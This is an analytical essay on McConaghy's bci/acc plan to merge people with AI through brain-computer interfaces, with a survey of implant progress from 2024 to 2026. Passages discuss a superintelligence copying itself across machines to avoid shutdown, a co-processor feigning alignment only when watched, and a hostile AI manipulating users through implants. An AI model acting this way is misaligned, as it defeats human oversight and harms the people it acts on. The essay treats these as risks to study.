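Buterin leaves merging with AI to the long run, but Trent McConaghy wants to start within a few years because he thinks people will otherwise lose out to machines. McConaghy spent years building software that helps engineers design computer chips, then founded Ocean Protocol, a blockchain project for sharing data and AI. In 2016 he first wrote publicly about brain-computer interfaces as an answer to superintelligence, after putting it off because the idea sounded wild. By early 2024 the press was covering AI risk heavily and e/acc had a following, so he published a full essay on what he called bci/acc.

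Hardly anyone had made the case at length before. *Brain-computer interfaces and AI alignment*, a 2021 LessWrong post, reports looking for a good written defence of the idea and not finding one.

McConaghy discussed his essay with Jim Rutt in February 2024, on The Jim Rutt Show episode *Trent McConaghy on AI & Brain-Computer Interface Accelerationism (bci/acc)*. He described bci/acc as part of e/acc, and he shares its optimism and its dislike of slowing down. But his argument starts from the danger of AI, which e/acc's founders mostly dismiss. He expects superintelligence in three to ten years, based on his reading and conversations. Rutt guessed it would take more than ten.

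### People as ants

McConaghy explains the danger by comparing people to ants. People are more than a thousand times smarter than ants and don't consult them about anything. If a superintelligence is a thousand times smarter than people, people would be in the ants' position. He doesn't claim that it would be hostile. He says the chance that it respects human rights might be 10% or 90%, and that a reasonable chance it won't is enough to worry about.

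The analogy leaves out that ants didn't design us. Developers choose how to train an AI, so they have some influence over what it cares about. But McConaghy is right that people couldn't protect themselves by their own strength if that influence failed.

The analogy also weakens the case for his remedy. Someone with a thousand times the intelligence of an ordinary person would be as far above the rest of us as an equally intelligent AI. McConaghy says that "at least a good chunk of humanity" has to become competitive, which leaves everyone else relying on the goodwill of the enhanced. They would at least begin with human relatives and sympathies. Still, Seth (2024), in *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, has reason to list inequality among the main problems with such implants.

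### The alternatives McConaghy rejects

McConaghy argues for brain-computer interfaces by elimination. In the slides for a talk, *bci/acc*, he gives a one-line rebuttal to each of the other responses to superintelligence. He told Rutt more about most of them.

Some technologists would let AI supersede humans. McConaghy attributes to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, the view that AI is the next stage of evolution. McConaghy concedes that this could happen, but as a human he wants humans to have a role in the future.

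Others would confine the AI and unplug it if it misbehaves. McConaghy answers that a superintelligence would have copied itself across many computers before anyone tried to unplug it. He compares it to Bitcoin, which runs on tens of thousands of machines that nobody can switch off all at once. The comparison somewhat overstates how easily an AI could spread, since the most capable systems need racks of specialised chips and could run in fewer places. He thinks more elaborate confinement would also fail, because people are gullible. The hacker Kevin Mitnick, for example, got into many computer systems by telephoning the staff and persuading them to help him.

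McConaghy writes that there are "no actual brakes" to slow AI development. Like Vinge and Hsu, he thinks a single defector would defeat any slowdown, and he doubts that the United States or China will take that chance. He also expects governments to use safety as an excuse for surveillance, and says that a delay doesn't solve the underlying problem. Rutt, who also thinks a slowdown won't happen, pointed out that people like Yudkowsky want the delay so that they can work on a solution.

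McConaghy also wants more time. He describes AI and brain-computer interfaces as being in a horse race that "our horse is losing", and the obvious way to help the interfaces catch up is to slow AI down. If AI needs five years and the interfaces need ten, a five-year pause in AI development would help bci/acc more than any amount of enthusiasm. He may be right to doubt that governments can arrange a pause, but his own plan gives him a strong reason to want one.

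He is more sympathetic to e/acc's proposal to speed everything up and let many AIs check one another. He told Rutt it was healthy and realistic, and compared it to the three branches of the American government. But in his slides he objects that it does nothing to stop AI from overtaking people. He is right to object, because a balance among AIs might protect people no better than the balance among Poland's neighbours protected Poland.

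In his slides, McConaghy responds with a clown emoji to the idea of having an AGI solve the problem. OpenAI had announced a serious plan of this kind in 2023, so the idea deserved a fuller response. He presumably means that we would have to trust the AGI before we could rely on its help. He also rejects trying to align a finished AI system by wrapping safety measures around it, because users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past such measures.

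He doesn't quite reject aligning an AI as it grows, and he includes this approach in his own plan. On a slide, he asks whether we can align something a thousand times smarter than us and answers, "Start with 1x," meaning that we would begin with a system about as capable as a person and keep it aligned as it improves.

### A co-processor that grows with the connection

The remaining item on McConaghy's list is to give people a "competitive substrate", the substrate being the material a mind runs on. Brains hardly change from one generation to the next, while silicon chips have improved exponentially for decades, so he wants human minds to run partly on silicon. One way would be uploading, or copying a brain into software. McConaghy thinks uploading is a scientific problem that nobody will solve in time, while brain-computer interfaces now mainly need engineering.

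His plan for each person goes roughly like this:

1. An interface connects the brain to a silicon co-processor that starts out much weaker, with perhaps 10% of the brain's power.
2. The brain corrects the co-processor in real time, so that it learns to serve the person's goals.
3. As engineers increase the bandwidth, the co-processor gets more computing power. It rises to 50% of the brain's, then 80%, then equality.
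4. It keeps growing to twice the brain's power, then ten times, then a thousand. By then most of the person's thinking happens on silicon.
5. When the body is dying, the person disconnects the brain and carries on without it.

The correction in step 2 resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots. People rate a model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. McConaghy wants to do this continuously for each individual, using signals straight from the brain. If the co-processor drafts a sarcastic reply to a colleague and its owner winces, that reaction trains it not to write like that. Speech is too slow to carry all these reactions, which is why he cares so much about bandwidth.

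A faster connection doesn't make the brain faster, though. Suppose a person can judge ten of the co-processor's decisions each second. If the co-processor becomes a thousand times more powerful and makes 10,000 decisions a second, the person can still judge only one in a thousand, even if the connection is wide enough to deliver them all. A commenter on the LessWrong post *We have to Upgrade* similarly argues that human thinking speed is the bottleneck, and adds that an AI trying to help will understand ordinary speech very well anyway.

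Checking one decision in a thousand might be enough if the co-processor has really taken on its owner's values, but not if it has only learned to behave well when its owner is paying attention. Telling these two apart is the ordinary problem of alignment, and connecting the co-processor to a brain hasn't solved it. McConaghy told Rutt that direct correction works until the co-processor is about as powerful as the brain, or perhaps two to five times as powerful. After that, he hopes it will stay aligned because of its history, and he acknowledges that it may come to feel more like a child than a part of oneself.

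His numbers don't always fit his rule that computing power should grow with bandwidth. In *A solarpunk future from today's AI, blockchain, and brain technologies*, another set of slides, he promises a thousand times more bandwidth and a million times more computing power. Each unit of bandwidth would then have to control a thousand times as much computing power. In *bci/acc* he promises at least a hundredfold increase in both, which would keep the ratio steady.

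It is also hard to say when a co-processor is as powerful as a brain. McConaghy equates one person with 20 petaflops, or 20 million billion calculations a second, a figure he borrowed from the programmer George Hotz. He told Rutt that chips had reached human level about ten years earlier, yet no computer in 2014 could hold a sensible conversation. "Start with 1x" is a sound precaution only if 1x refers to what the system can do, which the number of calculations doesn't measure.

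### Implants first or wearables first

McConaghy sees three obstacles to getting high-bandwidth interfaces to millions of people: engineering, regulatory approval and public acceptance. Neuralink is tackling them in that order. It built an implant, got permission to test it on patients, and had announced its first human recipient just before the interview. It hopes healthy people will want one later.

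The other route is to gain acceptance first. A company sells a wearable device that people want for its own sake and that needs no surgery and little regulation. Customers then ask for better performance, and each new model increases bandwidth until only implants or optogenetics can provide more. Optogenetics adds genes to neurons so that light can make them fire.

McConaghy has several products in mind for the wearable route:

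- **Silent messaging**, or "sming", would let people send a text by thinking it and read the reply as subtitles on their glasses.
- **Internal dialogue** would let them put silent questions to a chatbot, such as what the capital of Portugal is or whether someone is lying.
- **Perfect memory** would record everything through a camera in the glasses and let the wearer search it by thought. Wearers could also send a memory to a friend's phone.
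- **Mind meld** would be a conversation in pictures. One person imagines a scene, an AI draws it, and the other person responds with another picture.

Rutt had bought Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, and found no use for it. He doubted anyone would wear a bulky headset to send slow messages when they could take out a phone, and thought a new product had to be about five times better. McConaghy agreed, and hoped dozens of companies would try different ideas until some caught on.

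Applications such as silent messaging might catch on without devices that read anyone's brain. Stephen Hawking typed with a switch in his hand, and later with a sensor that detected twitches in his cheek, although McConaghy cited him as someone who typed his books by EEG, with electrodes on the scalp. A startup called AlterEgo has since built something close to silent messaging, and UploadVR reports that it isn't a brain-computer interface either, because it detects faint signals in the body's speech system rather than in the brain. If people are happy with devices like this, there may never be enough demand for surgical implants. McConaghy calls eye tracking a "poor man's BCI" that will get people used to the idea, but it could just as well leave them with no reason to want an actual BCI.

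The method McConaghy proposes for picture conversations is slow. He hopes to detect images in the visual cortex by shining near-infrared light through the skull to measure blood flow, which takes several seconds to respond to a thought. Rutt imagined people exchanging images every 25 milliseconds, and he suspected that this would require deep implants.

McConaghy expects healthy people to accept surgery because they will envy patients whose implants outperform ordinary brains. That could happen, but it hasn't yet. Nexithon Technologies' *The Rules for Brain Augmentation Arrived Before the Augmentation* (2026) quotes a November 2026 report by the research institute RAND Europe, which found that no interface on sale had reliably taken anyone beyond normal human ability in real-world conditions.

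He also accuses regulators of "bike-shedding", which means focusing on trivial matters at the expense of important ones. He thinks they spend 95% of their attention on whether a device is safe for patients with a particular ailment and 5% on the existential risk to everyone. If Western governments won't approve implants for healthy people, he expects "hungry smaller nations" to do so first.

But patient safety matters more when more people have the operation. If, hypothetically, one operation in a hundred caused serious harm, giving implants to 100 million healthy people would seriously harm a million of them. Preventing extinction might justify that harm, but a regulator would first need good evidence that the implants would prevent it. So far, the only support for that claim is McConaghy's argument.

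### Privacy of thought

McConaghy thinks privacy is probably the biggest barrier to implants, because a device that reads thoughts could pass them to a government, a criminal or a jealous partner. His answer comes from Bitcoin, whose owners each hold a secret key, a sort of password, that is needed to spend their coins. He adapts their saying "not your keys, not your coins" to "not your keys, not your thoughts". People would encrypt their brain data and keep the key themselves, and decentralised networks would store the data so that no single company controlled it. He admits that this is not a full solution and that people have barely explored it.

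Keys would protect stored recordings but not the signal while the device decodes it, so users would still have to trust whoever made the chip and wrote its software. A key is also little help to someone whose employer or government demands that they unlock their recordings.

Attackers may not need the key. Madhavapeddy (2026), announcing a study of security flaws in brain-computer interfaces, listed ways to forge brain signals, replay old ones, plant backdoors and listen in on unencrypted radio links. Forged signals would be especially dangerous under bci/acc because the co-processor learns its owner's values from brain signals, so an attacker could use fake ones to teach it different values.

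### A way in for a hostile AI

Rutt raised a worse possibility, that a superintelligence might hack humans through a brain-computer interface. The idea occurred to him just after he and McConaghy had agreed that the best hackers succeed by manipulating people. An AI that has only words and pictures can try to persuade people, but Rutt said one that can "play my neurons" could make him do anything.

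McConaghy replied that the co-processor would exchange far more information with its owner's brain than with the outside world, so the owner's feedback would keep it aligned. He argued that if it is part of you, it makes no sense to say it has hacked you. He then conceded that it might only pretend to be part of you and fully convince your brain. Rutt said that is what he would do if he were a malevolent artificial superintelligence.

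The reply assumes that the co-processor is already on your side, which is what Rutt was questioning. The wide connection that McConaghy relies on makes the problem worse if it runs in both directions. A system that learns from your approval can get more of it by doing what you want or by changing what you want. A chatbot can change what you want a little through flattery, but a device that stimulates neurons could act on the feelings it is supposed to learn from. McConaghy argued against cages because people are gullible, but that gullibility is also a problem for his own proposal, which connects the AI directly to their brains.

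A read-only interface would be safer. The brain would send its signals directly, and the co-processor would return its output through a screen or an earpiece. But information would reach the brain no faster than it does now, and the co-processor would feel less like part of oneself. McConaghy's slides show an interface that can "read & write".

Others share Rutt's worry. MIT's *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), an essay on neural interfaces that use AI, warns that without care "we could forfeit sovereignty over the mind".

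### The race against AI without a brain attached

Rutt also doubted that bci/acc would deal with the most dangerous systems. He said that an AI that has to work coherently with a human brain may lag far behind one that doesn't, so taming the first kind might leave the more capable kind uncontrolled.

McConaghy's rule creates this lag. He keeps the co-processor safe by letting it grow only as fast as the bandwidth does, while other AIs have no such limit. Suppose the co-processor and an independent AI start out equally powerful, with bandwidth doubling every two years and the independent AI's power doubling every year. After ten years, the co-processor is 32 times as powerful as it was and the independent AI 1,024 times, so the co-processor has 1/32 of the independent AI's power. These growth rates are invented, but the gap keeps widening whenever bandwidth grows more slowly than AI.

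An owner could close the gap by letting the co-processor grow faster than the connection. The brain would then supervise less and less of the co-processor, which would become more like the independent AIs it was supposed to compete with. A co-processor can stay both closely supervised and fully competitive only if bandwidth keeps up with AI indefinitely. McConaghy acknowledged to Rutt that this constraint might cause people to lose the race, and called it "a big open question".

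McConaghy hopes that resources will make up the difference. Humans own the money, the chips and the factories today, while a newly built AI owns nothing. But companies give AI resources because it earns them money. McConaghy told Rutt that Meta was buying 350,000 of Nvidia's best chips. And if people could agree to withhold resources from independent AIs, they would have a way to slow AI down, which he says doesn't exist.

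Rutt offered McConaghy an encouraging example from chess. By Rutt's count, teams of people and computers could still beat the best computers for about 18 years after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s. McConaghy had seen the same thing in his own field. His early software designed circuits by itself, and engineers rejected many of the designs for breaking constraints that nobody had included in the program. The software improved once he brought the engineers back into the process.

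These are good reasons to keep people involved, but the chess players and engineers all used ordinary screens and keyboards and didn't need implants. The advantage also didn't last in chess, where people now add nothing to the best programs. Rutt suspected that with AI the 18 years might shrink to 1.8.

A later manifesto, *Phase Lock* (Pugnet, 2026), also tries to address the independent AIs. It contrasts "alignment-by-control", which constrains AI from outside, with "alignment-by-integration", which couples AI directly to human values and intentions. Pugnet thinks that control can work for a few more years but only integration will last, and that people have a short time to set the terms. Much of this repeats McConaghy's argument, but Pugnet also wants developers to train AI on brain data, so that it learns people's values directly instead of inferring them from what people write.

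If that worked, developers could align the most powerful systems without attaching a brain to each one, which would answer Rutt's point about the Lamborghini. It might well give developers a more accurate picture of what people want. But knowing what people want is different from caring about it, and a con artist also benefits from knowing what a victim wants.

### Whether the silicon survivor is the same person

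McConaghy asks Rutt's listeners to imagine being 90 and on their deathbed, with a brain that is about to fail and a silicon side a thousand times more powerful. "You clip it like a fingernail," he says of the brain. He expects that what remains will still be you, since most of your thinking will already take place on the silicon side. In Wilser's *The Rise of Brain Computer Interfaces (BCI)*, the notes to another podcast, the brain is discarded at 94.

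To support this, McConaghy says that people are "natural-born cyborgs", a phrase he credits to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, though it is the title of a 2003 book by the philosopher Andy Clark. A bicycle comes to feel like part of you when you ride it, and he thinks a co-processor would too. He is probably right about the feeling, but feeling that a device is part of you doesn't show that you could live on in it after your body dies.

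Even if the silicon has most of the computing power, whether a person survives the loss of their brain depends on which parts of them have moved across. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than its owner, but the owner doesn't survive in it. If the silicon does the planning and calculation while the brain still holds the memories, affections and sense of humour, then removing the brain kills the person, even though the silicon that remains is a very capable assistant.

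Philosophers who defend uploading often imagine a surgeon who replaces one neuron at a time with a chip that does exactly the same job. The patient never notices a change, so it is hard to say when the patient could have died. McConaghy's plan, by contrast, adds a second system next to the brain without replacing any of it. He hopes that a mind will emerge on the silicon side and that it will be yours. The LessWrong post *Research direction* suggests a mechanism that would suit his purpose better. The post, whose writers stress that they are not neuroscientists, proposes training an artificial neural network to predict the activity of a person's neurons and to write activity back. A network that did this well enough for the whole brain might gradually learn to do what the brain does.

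Even then, suppose the person cuts the connection a week before dying. The old man in the bed is awake and frightened, while a computer across the room says that it is him and that it feels fine. They can't be the same individual, because there are two of them. If a person is a living human animal, then the original person is the man in the bed, and he is about to die. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that identity isn't what matters in such cases. On his view, if the computer has the man's memories, character and plans, the man has nearly everything worth wanting in survival. McConaghy's ending could then be a good one, provided that the silicon has inherited these things and is conscious.

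Asking the silicon side whether it is the user wouldn't settle the question. McConaghy says it "will definitely argue that it's you", whether or not it is. A healthy user could at least disconnect for an afternoon and let friends question the silicon side about old holidays and private jokes. That would test its memory and character, but not whether it experiences anything.

The last step brings McConaghy back towards e/acc. In *bci/acc*, he predicts a future of "Sovereign General Intelligences", some descended from AI, some from humans and some from both, all running on blockchains. A later set of slides, *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, drops the blockchains but still ends with minds that run purely on silicon. Verdon would be content with such a future too, but McConaghy cares more about who is in it. He told Rutt that a world in which some of those minds have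 a human past was worth fighting for. But if the mind that survives on silicon is not the same person as the original user, that user will still die, and the future will belong to machines.

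## What brain-computer interfaces can do, and whether they could keep pace with AI (2024 to 2026)

McConaghy's plan works only if interfaces become much faster soon. Several companies have put implants in people, so there is some evidence of how fast the devices are and how quickly they are improving.

### Who has an implant

Neuralink attracts the most attention. Its N1 implant sits in a hole in the skull and has 1,024 electrodes on threads that reach into the cortex. In the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, most of the threads slipped out of place within weeks. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports Musk's estimate that 10 to 15% of Arbaugh's electrodes worked. Arbaugh could still play chess on a computer because engineers adjusted the decoder to get more from the remaining signals. In July 2026 Neuralink showed a participant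 steering a powered wheelchair, and 钛媒体's *420亿估值背后* (2026) reports that the company is also studying control of a robotic arm.

In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed Neuralink to begin LINK, a pivotal trial, the kind of study a company needs before it can ask to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's studies so far. Neuralink hasn't said how many will join LINK or when it will end, and even a successful trial wouldn't guarantee approval.

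Synchron, a competitor, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons push a mesh tube, much like a heart stent, through a vein in the neck until it lies beside the motor cortex. In 2024 the company reported that none of the six patients in its American trial had died or suffered lasting disability because of the device in the first year. But the tube has only 16 electrodes, and the wall of the vein separates them from the neurons. In an early Australian study, two men typed 14 and 20 correct characters a minute, using an eye tracker to point and the implant only to click.

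Paradromics, a Texas company, uses electrodes that penetrate the cortex, as Neuralink does. In September 2026 it announced that its first long-term participant, a Michigan woman with motor neuron disease, had used the implant to talk to her grandchildren on the phone in words she chose herself. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million from OpenAI and others. It wants to replace electrodes with molecules that attach to neurons, and to communicate by ultrasound. That would suit healthy customers better than surgery, but at launch the company had a research programme and no device.

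In March 2026, China's medical regulator approved NEO for people with spinal cord injuries, making China the first country to approve an implant of this kind for sale. NEO, from Tsinghua University and the company Neuracle, has eight electrodes that rest on the membrane around the brain. Patients use it to close an air-powered glove around objects. Other Chinese teams have implanted devices with 64 and 128 electrodes. In 2025, seven government bodies set a goal of having two or three world-leading companies in the field by 2030.

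The first implant to reach the market has less than a hundredth as many electrodes as Neuralink's because regulators approve a device when its benefits to patients clearly outweigh its risks. That is easier to show for a simple implant that stays outside the brain. McConaghy needs the devices with the most electrodes to reach healthy people first, but the approval process favours simpler devices for patients.

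### Cursor control and decoded speech

In October 2026 Neuralink reported that a participant had controlled a cursor at 11.32 bits per second. The figure measures how quickly and accurately someone picks targets, not how fast the pointer moves (Antipov, *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, 2026). On a screen with 1,024 squares, each correct choice would convey ten bits, so 11.32 bits per second would mean about 68 correct choices a minute. An able-bodied person with a mouse usually reaches 8 to 10 bits per second, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026).

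Neuralink also trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of its participants' brain recordings to find patterns that stay stable while the signals from individual neurons drift. Some decoders then lasted for weeks instead of days, and some users needed about ten minutes of calibration a week rather than ten minutes a day. For someone who depends on the device, that may matter more than the speed record.

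Matching a mouse is a wonderful result for a paralysed person, but it is less impressive as evidence for bci/acc. In 2017 researchers at Stanford reported that three volunteers had reached between 1.4 and 3.7 bits per second. Teams use different tests, so the comparison is rough, but a rise from 3.7 to 11.32 in nine years means doubling about every five and a half years. If AI doubled in power every year, it would improve more than 500-fold in the time the interface took to improve threefold. In August 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would beat the record by orders of magnitude and mentioned 100 bits per second, about nine times what the company had reached two years later.

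Speech decoding has improved faster. When a paralysed person tries to say a sentence, the implant records activity in the part of the cortex that controls the mouth and throat, and a decoder converts that activity into speech sounds. A language model then picks the most likely words.

| Team | Speed, words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 62 | 23.8% |
| University of California, San Francisco, 2023 | 78 | about 25% |
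| University of California, Davis, 2024 | about 32 | under 3% |
| Neuralink, 2026 | 75 | 5.8% |

The San Francisco team used a vocabulary of about 1,000 words, and the others used 125,000. The Neuralink figures come from one participant's first week, in a study that will recruit about six people. Chinese news site IT之家's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) points out that the company hasn't described the test or said how well the performance holds up over time. If errors occur at random, a 15-word sentence comes out perfectly about 2% of the time at Stanford's error rate and 41% of the time at Neuralink's.

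The Davis team has the best evidence that an implant can be useful for years. In June 2026 it published results from Casey Harrell, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Over 19 months he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours and produced over 180,000 sentences. When he read out set sentences, it got 99.2% of words right. 老孙去也 (2026), in *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名*, argues that his record is more telling than Neuralink's 75 words a minute. Harrell's family learned to start the system without a researcher present, and Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that Harrell works full time.

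Harrell's totals average about 47 sentences an hour. He presumably spent most of that time listening, reading or thinking, like anyone at work, so a decoder twice as fast would not have doubled what he got done.

Typing is another option for people who can't speak but can still attempt finger movements. In a trial by the BrainGate group, participants tried to press the keys of an ordinary keyboard. One typed 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*.

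### What devices can write to the brain

McConaghy also wants the co-processor to send its output back to the brain, and the technology for this is much cruder. Cochlear implants have given more than a million deaf people some hearing, but they stimulate a nerve outside the brain. Electrodes in the part of the cortex that handles touch let a paralysed man in Pittsburgh feel when a robotic hand made contact, and he moved objects about twice as fast as without that feeling. In 2021 a Spanish team put 96 electrodes in a blind woman's visual cortex. She saw points of light and could recognise some letters.

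Research on memory comes closest to what McConaghy wants. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded activity in the hippocampus of epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes there for medical reasons, while they memorised pictures. They modelled the patterns that came before successful recall, then stimulated the hippocampus with those patterns. The patients' scores on memory tests rose by about 35%. This enhanced a brain function, which a phone can't do. But the patients already had damaged memories, and the device strengthened a process the brain already carries out. Nobody has transmitted a fact or an idea that the recipient didn't have before.

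### The estimate of ten bits per second

Musk and McConaghy both assume that the brain produces thoughts faster than the mouth and fingers can express them. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology disputed this in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024). They calculated information rates for many human activities, and nearly all were about 10 bits per second.

Their measure is how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person removes each second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, gives typing as an example. The choice of key counts because it changes the text, but how hard the typist hits it doesn't. A fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Each character of English carries about one bit, so the rate is about 10 bits per second.

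Information rates are similar in feats of memory. A Rubik's cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so it takes 65 bits to specify one. A champion who solves the cube blindfolded first studies it for about five and a half seconds, absorbing about 12 bits per second. The order of a shuffled deck of cards holds 226 bits, and the record for memorising one is just under 13 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Years of training seem to raise this rate by less than a factor of two.

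Zheng and Meister contrasted this with the roughly one billion bits per second that reach the senses, mostly through the eyes. Part of this gap arises because the eye compresses the picture before sending it to the brain. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate of only about 10 million bits per second for the nerve fibres that leave the retina. The two figures also measure different things, since the billion bits include every flicker of light and the ten include only what mattered to the task.

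Speech is less of an exception than it first seems. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) quotes an estimate of about 13 bits per second when researchers count by words. Counting by syllables gives about 39 bits per second across 17 languages, and languages that pack less information into each syllable are spoken faster. But the syllable calculation accounts only for how well one syllable predicts the next. A listener who follows the conversation can predict far more, so each word gives them less new information.

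The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Paradromics similarly says that coordinating the joints takes 465 bits per second. They are probably right, and this matters for a robotic arm, which should move as smoothly as a real one. It helps McConaghy less, because supervising a superintelligence would take deliberate thought.

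Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a far higher rate for the company's own implant, over 200 bits per second, or more than 20 times the first results from devices like Neuralink's. The company got this figure by playing tones to sheep and working out from their brain activity which tones they had heard. The test shows that the implant can carry a lot of information, but the rate isn't comparable to Neuralink's, because Neuralink's participants were making choices and the sheep were only hearing sounds.

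Jiang's paper separates three quantities that people call bandwidth: how much signal the electrodes pick up, how much a decoder can extract from it, and how much the person means to express. More electrodes directly increase the first, but they increase the third only until the person's own choices become the limit. For example, a decoder may detect a word that someone considered and rejected, and sending it would add data without conveying more of what the person meant to say.

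Jiang suggests that the brain may be unable to choose much faster because it evolved to run a body. Mammal brains vary in volume by a factor of thousands, yet their electrical rhythms have nearly the same frequencies, possibly because muscles work at similar speeds in all mammals. This evidence is suggestive at best, since all the existing measurements come from people using their bodies, and Jiang concedes that a faster stream of plans could exist inside the brain. If it does, speech implants should eventually reveal it, because their users could learn to talk faster than any mouth can move. So far, speech through implants is slower than ordinary conversation, which runs at about 150 words a minute.

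### A page of text

Suppose someone wants to write a page of 3,000 characters. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each would carry 4.7 bits, but English letters carry less because most are easy to guess from the ones before. *Considerations on Classical and Quantum Bits* gives a figure of 1 to 1.5 bits per letter. At one bit per character, the page holds 3,000 bits and would take five minutes to write at 10 bits per second.

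An average typist, at 40 words a minute, produces about 3.3 bits per second and needs 15 minutes to write a 600-word page. An interface that kept up with thought would cut that to five minutes. A link of a million bits per second could send the finished page in three milliseconds, but the writer would still need five minutes to decide what to write. The interface would therefore make writing at most three times as fast, and a healthy person can already get most of that gain by dictating.

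People who use AI can produce pages much faster than this. For example, someone might ask for eight drafts and choose the best. That choice conveys three bits, and the other 2,997 or so come from the AI and the person's request. This is a sensible way to write a routine letter, but it raises output by handing decisions to the AI, and bci/acc is supposed to keep people in charge of those decisions.

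McConaghy could give a better reply, because he wants the brain to correct the co-processor with immediate reactions, which needn't pass through deliberate choice. Electrodes can already detect a signal that the brain produces when it notices an error, usually within half a second. A high-bandwidth link might collect many such reactions at once, so the 10-bit limit may not apply to them. But people don't always endorse their reactions. Someone may flinch at an accurate medical diagnosis and smile at flattery, and a co-processor that learned from those reactions would serve its owner badly. The owner would then have to correct it through deliberate thought, which is limited to 10 bits per second.

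### Bostrom's objections and a formal model

Bostrom rejected implants as a route to superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He thought they would help patients a lot, but that healthy people would run serious risks for benefits they could mostly get from a device outside the body. The eyes already take in about 10 million bits per second, and a large part of the cortex interprets this data. More data would do little to improve thinking unless the rest of the brain improved too.

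Bostrom also doubted that brains could exchange ideas directly. Unlike computers, which share file formats, each brain develops its own way of representing a concept like "justice", so a pattern copied from one person's neurons would be meaningless in another's. If the brain could learn to interpret an arbitrary pattern delivered to the cortex, he argued, it could learn to interpret the same pattern on a screen, without surgery.

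His argument is strong against devices that only move information in and out of the brain, but weaker against those that change how well the brain works, such as Hampson's memory implant, because a screen can't do that. If implants ever make healthy people much smarter, they will probably do it by improving how the brain works, which doesn't depend on the bandwidth that bci/acc is trying to increase.

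Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, concluded that interfaces alone can't keep people competitive with advanced AI. The paper presents a formal model with three main steps and contains no experiments.

A natural brain has processing capacity Φ<sub>H</sub>, and a machine connected to it can add as much capacity as engineers like. Kitamura then assumes that the processing that makes a decision truly the user's own has to happen in the user's brain. The brain can exchange information with the machine no faster than it can process it, so the amount of consent it can give has a ceiling fixed by Φ<sub>H</sub>, however powerful the machine. Meanwhile the ability of AI grows exponentially, as

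Φ<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) = Φ<sub>AI</sub>(0) e<sup>*kt*</sup>,

and anything that grows exponentially passes any fixed ceiling. Kitamura's remedy is to add brain organoids, which are lumps of living brain tissue grown from stem cells, on the grounds that consent processed there would still be authentic.

The conclusion follows from the assumption about consent, so anyone who rejects that assumption has no reason to accept the conclusion. McConaghy would reject it, since he expects the silicon side to become part of the person. It is also odd to count new tissue as the user but not a machine that has learned from the user for decades, especially as Kitamura warns that large organoids might change who the user is. But the model does show how briefly a fixed improvement would keep people ahead. If AI doubles in ability every year, an interface that made people ten times as capable would keep them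 ahead for about three years and four months after AI had matched them unaided, and one that made them a thousand times as capable would do so for about ten years.

### Smarter people to work on AI safety

Some of the people most afraid of AI also want human enhancement, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky has argued for years that alignment is too hard for researchers at their present level. In his 2025 book with Soares, he proposes stopping the development of more powerful AI and using the time to make some people smart enough to solve alignment.

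This version avoids several of McConaghy's difficulties. It needs perhaps a few thousand volunteers, whereas bci/acc needs a good part of humanity. The volunteers would have to understand AI well enough to make it safe, but they wouldn't have to match its power. They could work directly on the most capable systems, so it wouldn't matter that those systems weren't connected to a brain. The obvious worry is that some volunteers would use their new abilities to build AI faster, because the best-paid jobs for such people are at AI companies.

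Implants may not be the best way to make people much more intelligent. In 2024 Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, surveyed methods of greatly increasing human intelligence, including interfaces that link brains to computers or to each other. He thought that changing the genes of embryos was the most promising. Researchers have already identified many of the thousands of genetic variants that affect intelligence, whereas nobody knows what to send through an electrode to make someone a better mathematician. But genetically enhanced children would need about 20 years to grow up. A safety researcher who expects superintelligence within five years would therefore need either a long pause in AI development or an implant that nobody knows how to design.

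### Surgery and manipulation

The longest safety record for implants in the cortex comes from BrainGate. In 2023 its researchers reported on 14 people who had electrodes implanted for a combined 12,203 days, or about 33 years. They counted six serious problems related to the device, roughly one for every five or six years of use, and no deaths, brain infections or lasting disabilities. That is an acceptable risk for someone who can't move or speak, but 14 people are too few to detect rare, severe complications. Surgeons have far more experience implanting deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease, and one or two patients in a hundred still have bleeding that causes symptoms.

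A customer competing with AI would also need upgrades. The co-processor could sit outside the body, where it is easy to replace, but the electrodes are in the brain, so each new generation would require another operation. Paradromics announced in October 2026 that its electrodes had recorded stable signals in two sheep for more than four years. That is encouraging for patients, who want an implant to last, but a customer trying to keep pace with AI who kept the same electrodes for a decade would have outdated hardware for most of that time.

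Brain stimulation can change what people want. In 2004 Dutch doctors described a 62-year-old man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and he ran up large debts. Without the stimulation he was rational but bedridden. His doctors switched it off and asked him to choose, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. The mania was an unintended effect of treatment meant to help him move. Rutt fears that a hostile AI could control people through their implants. To do so, it would only need to cause the same kind of effect deliberately, with no doctor there to switch the stimulation off.

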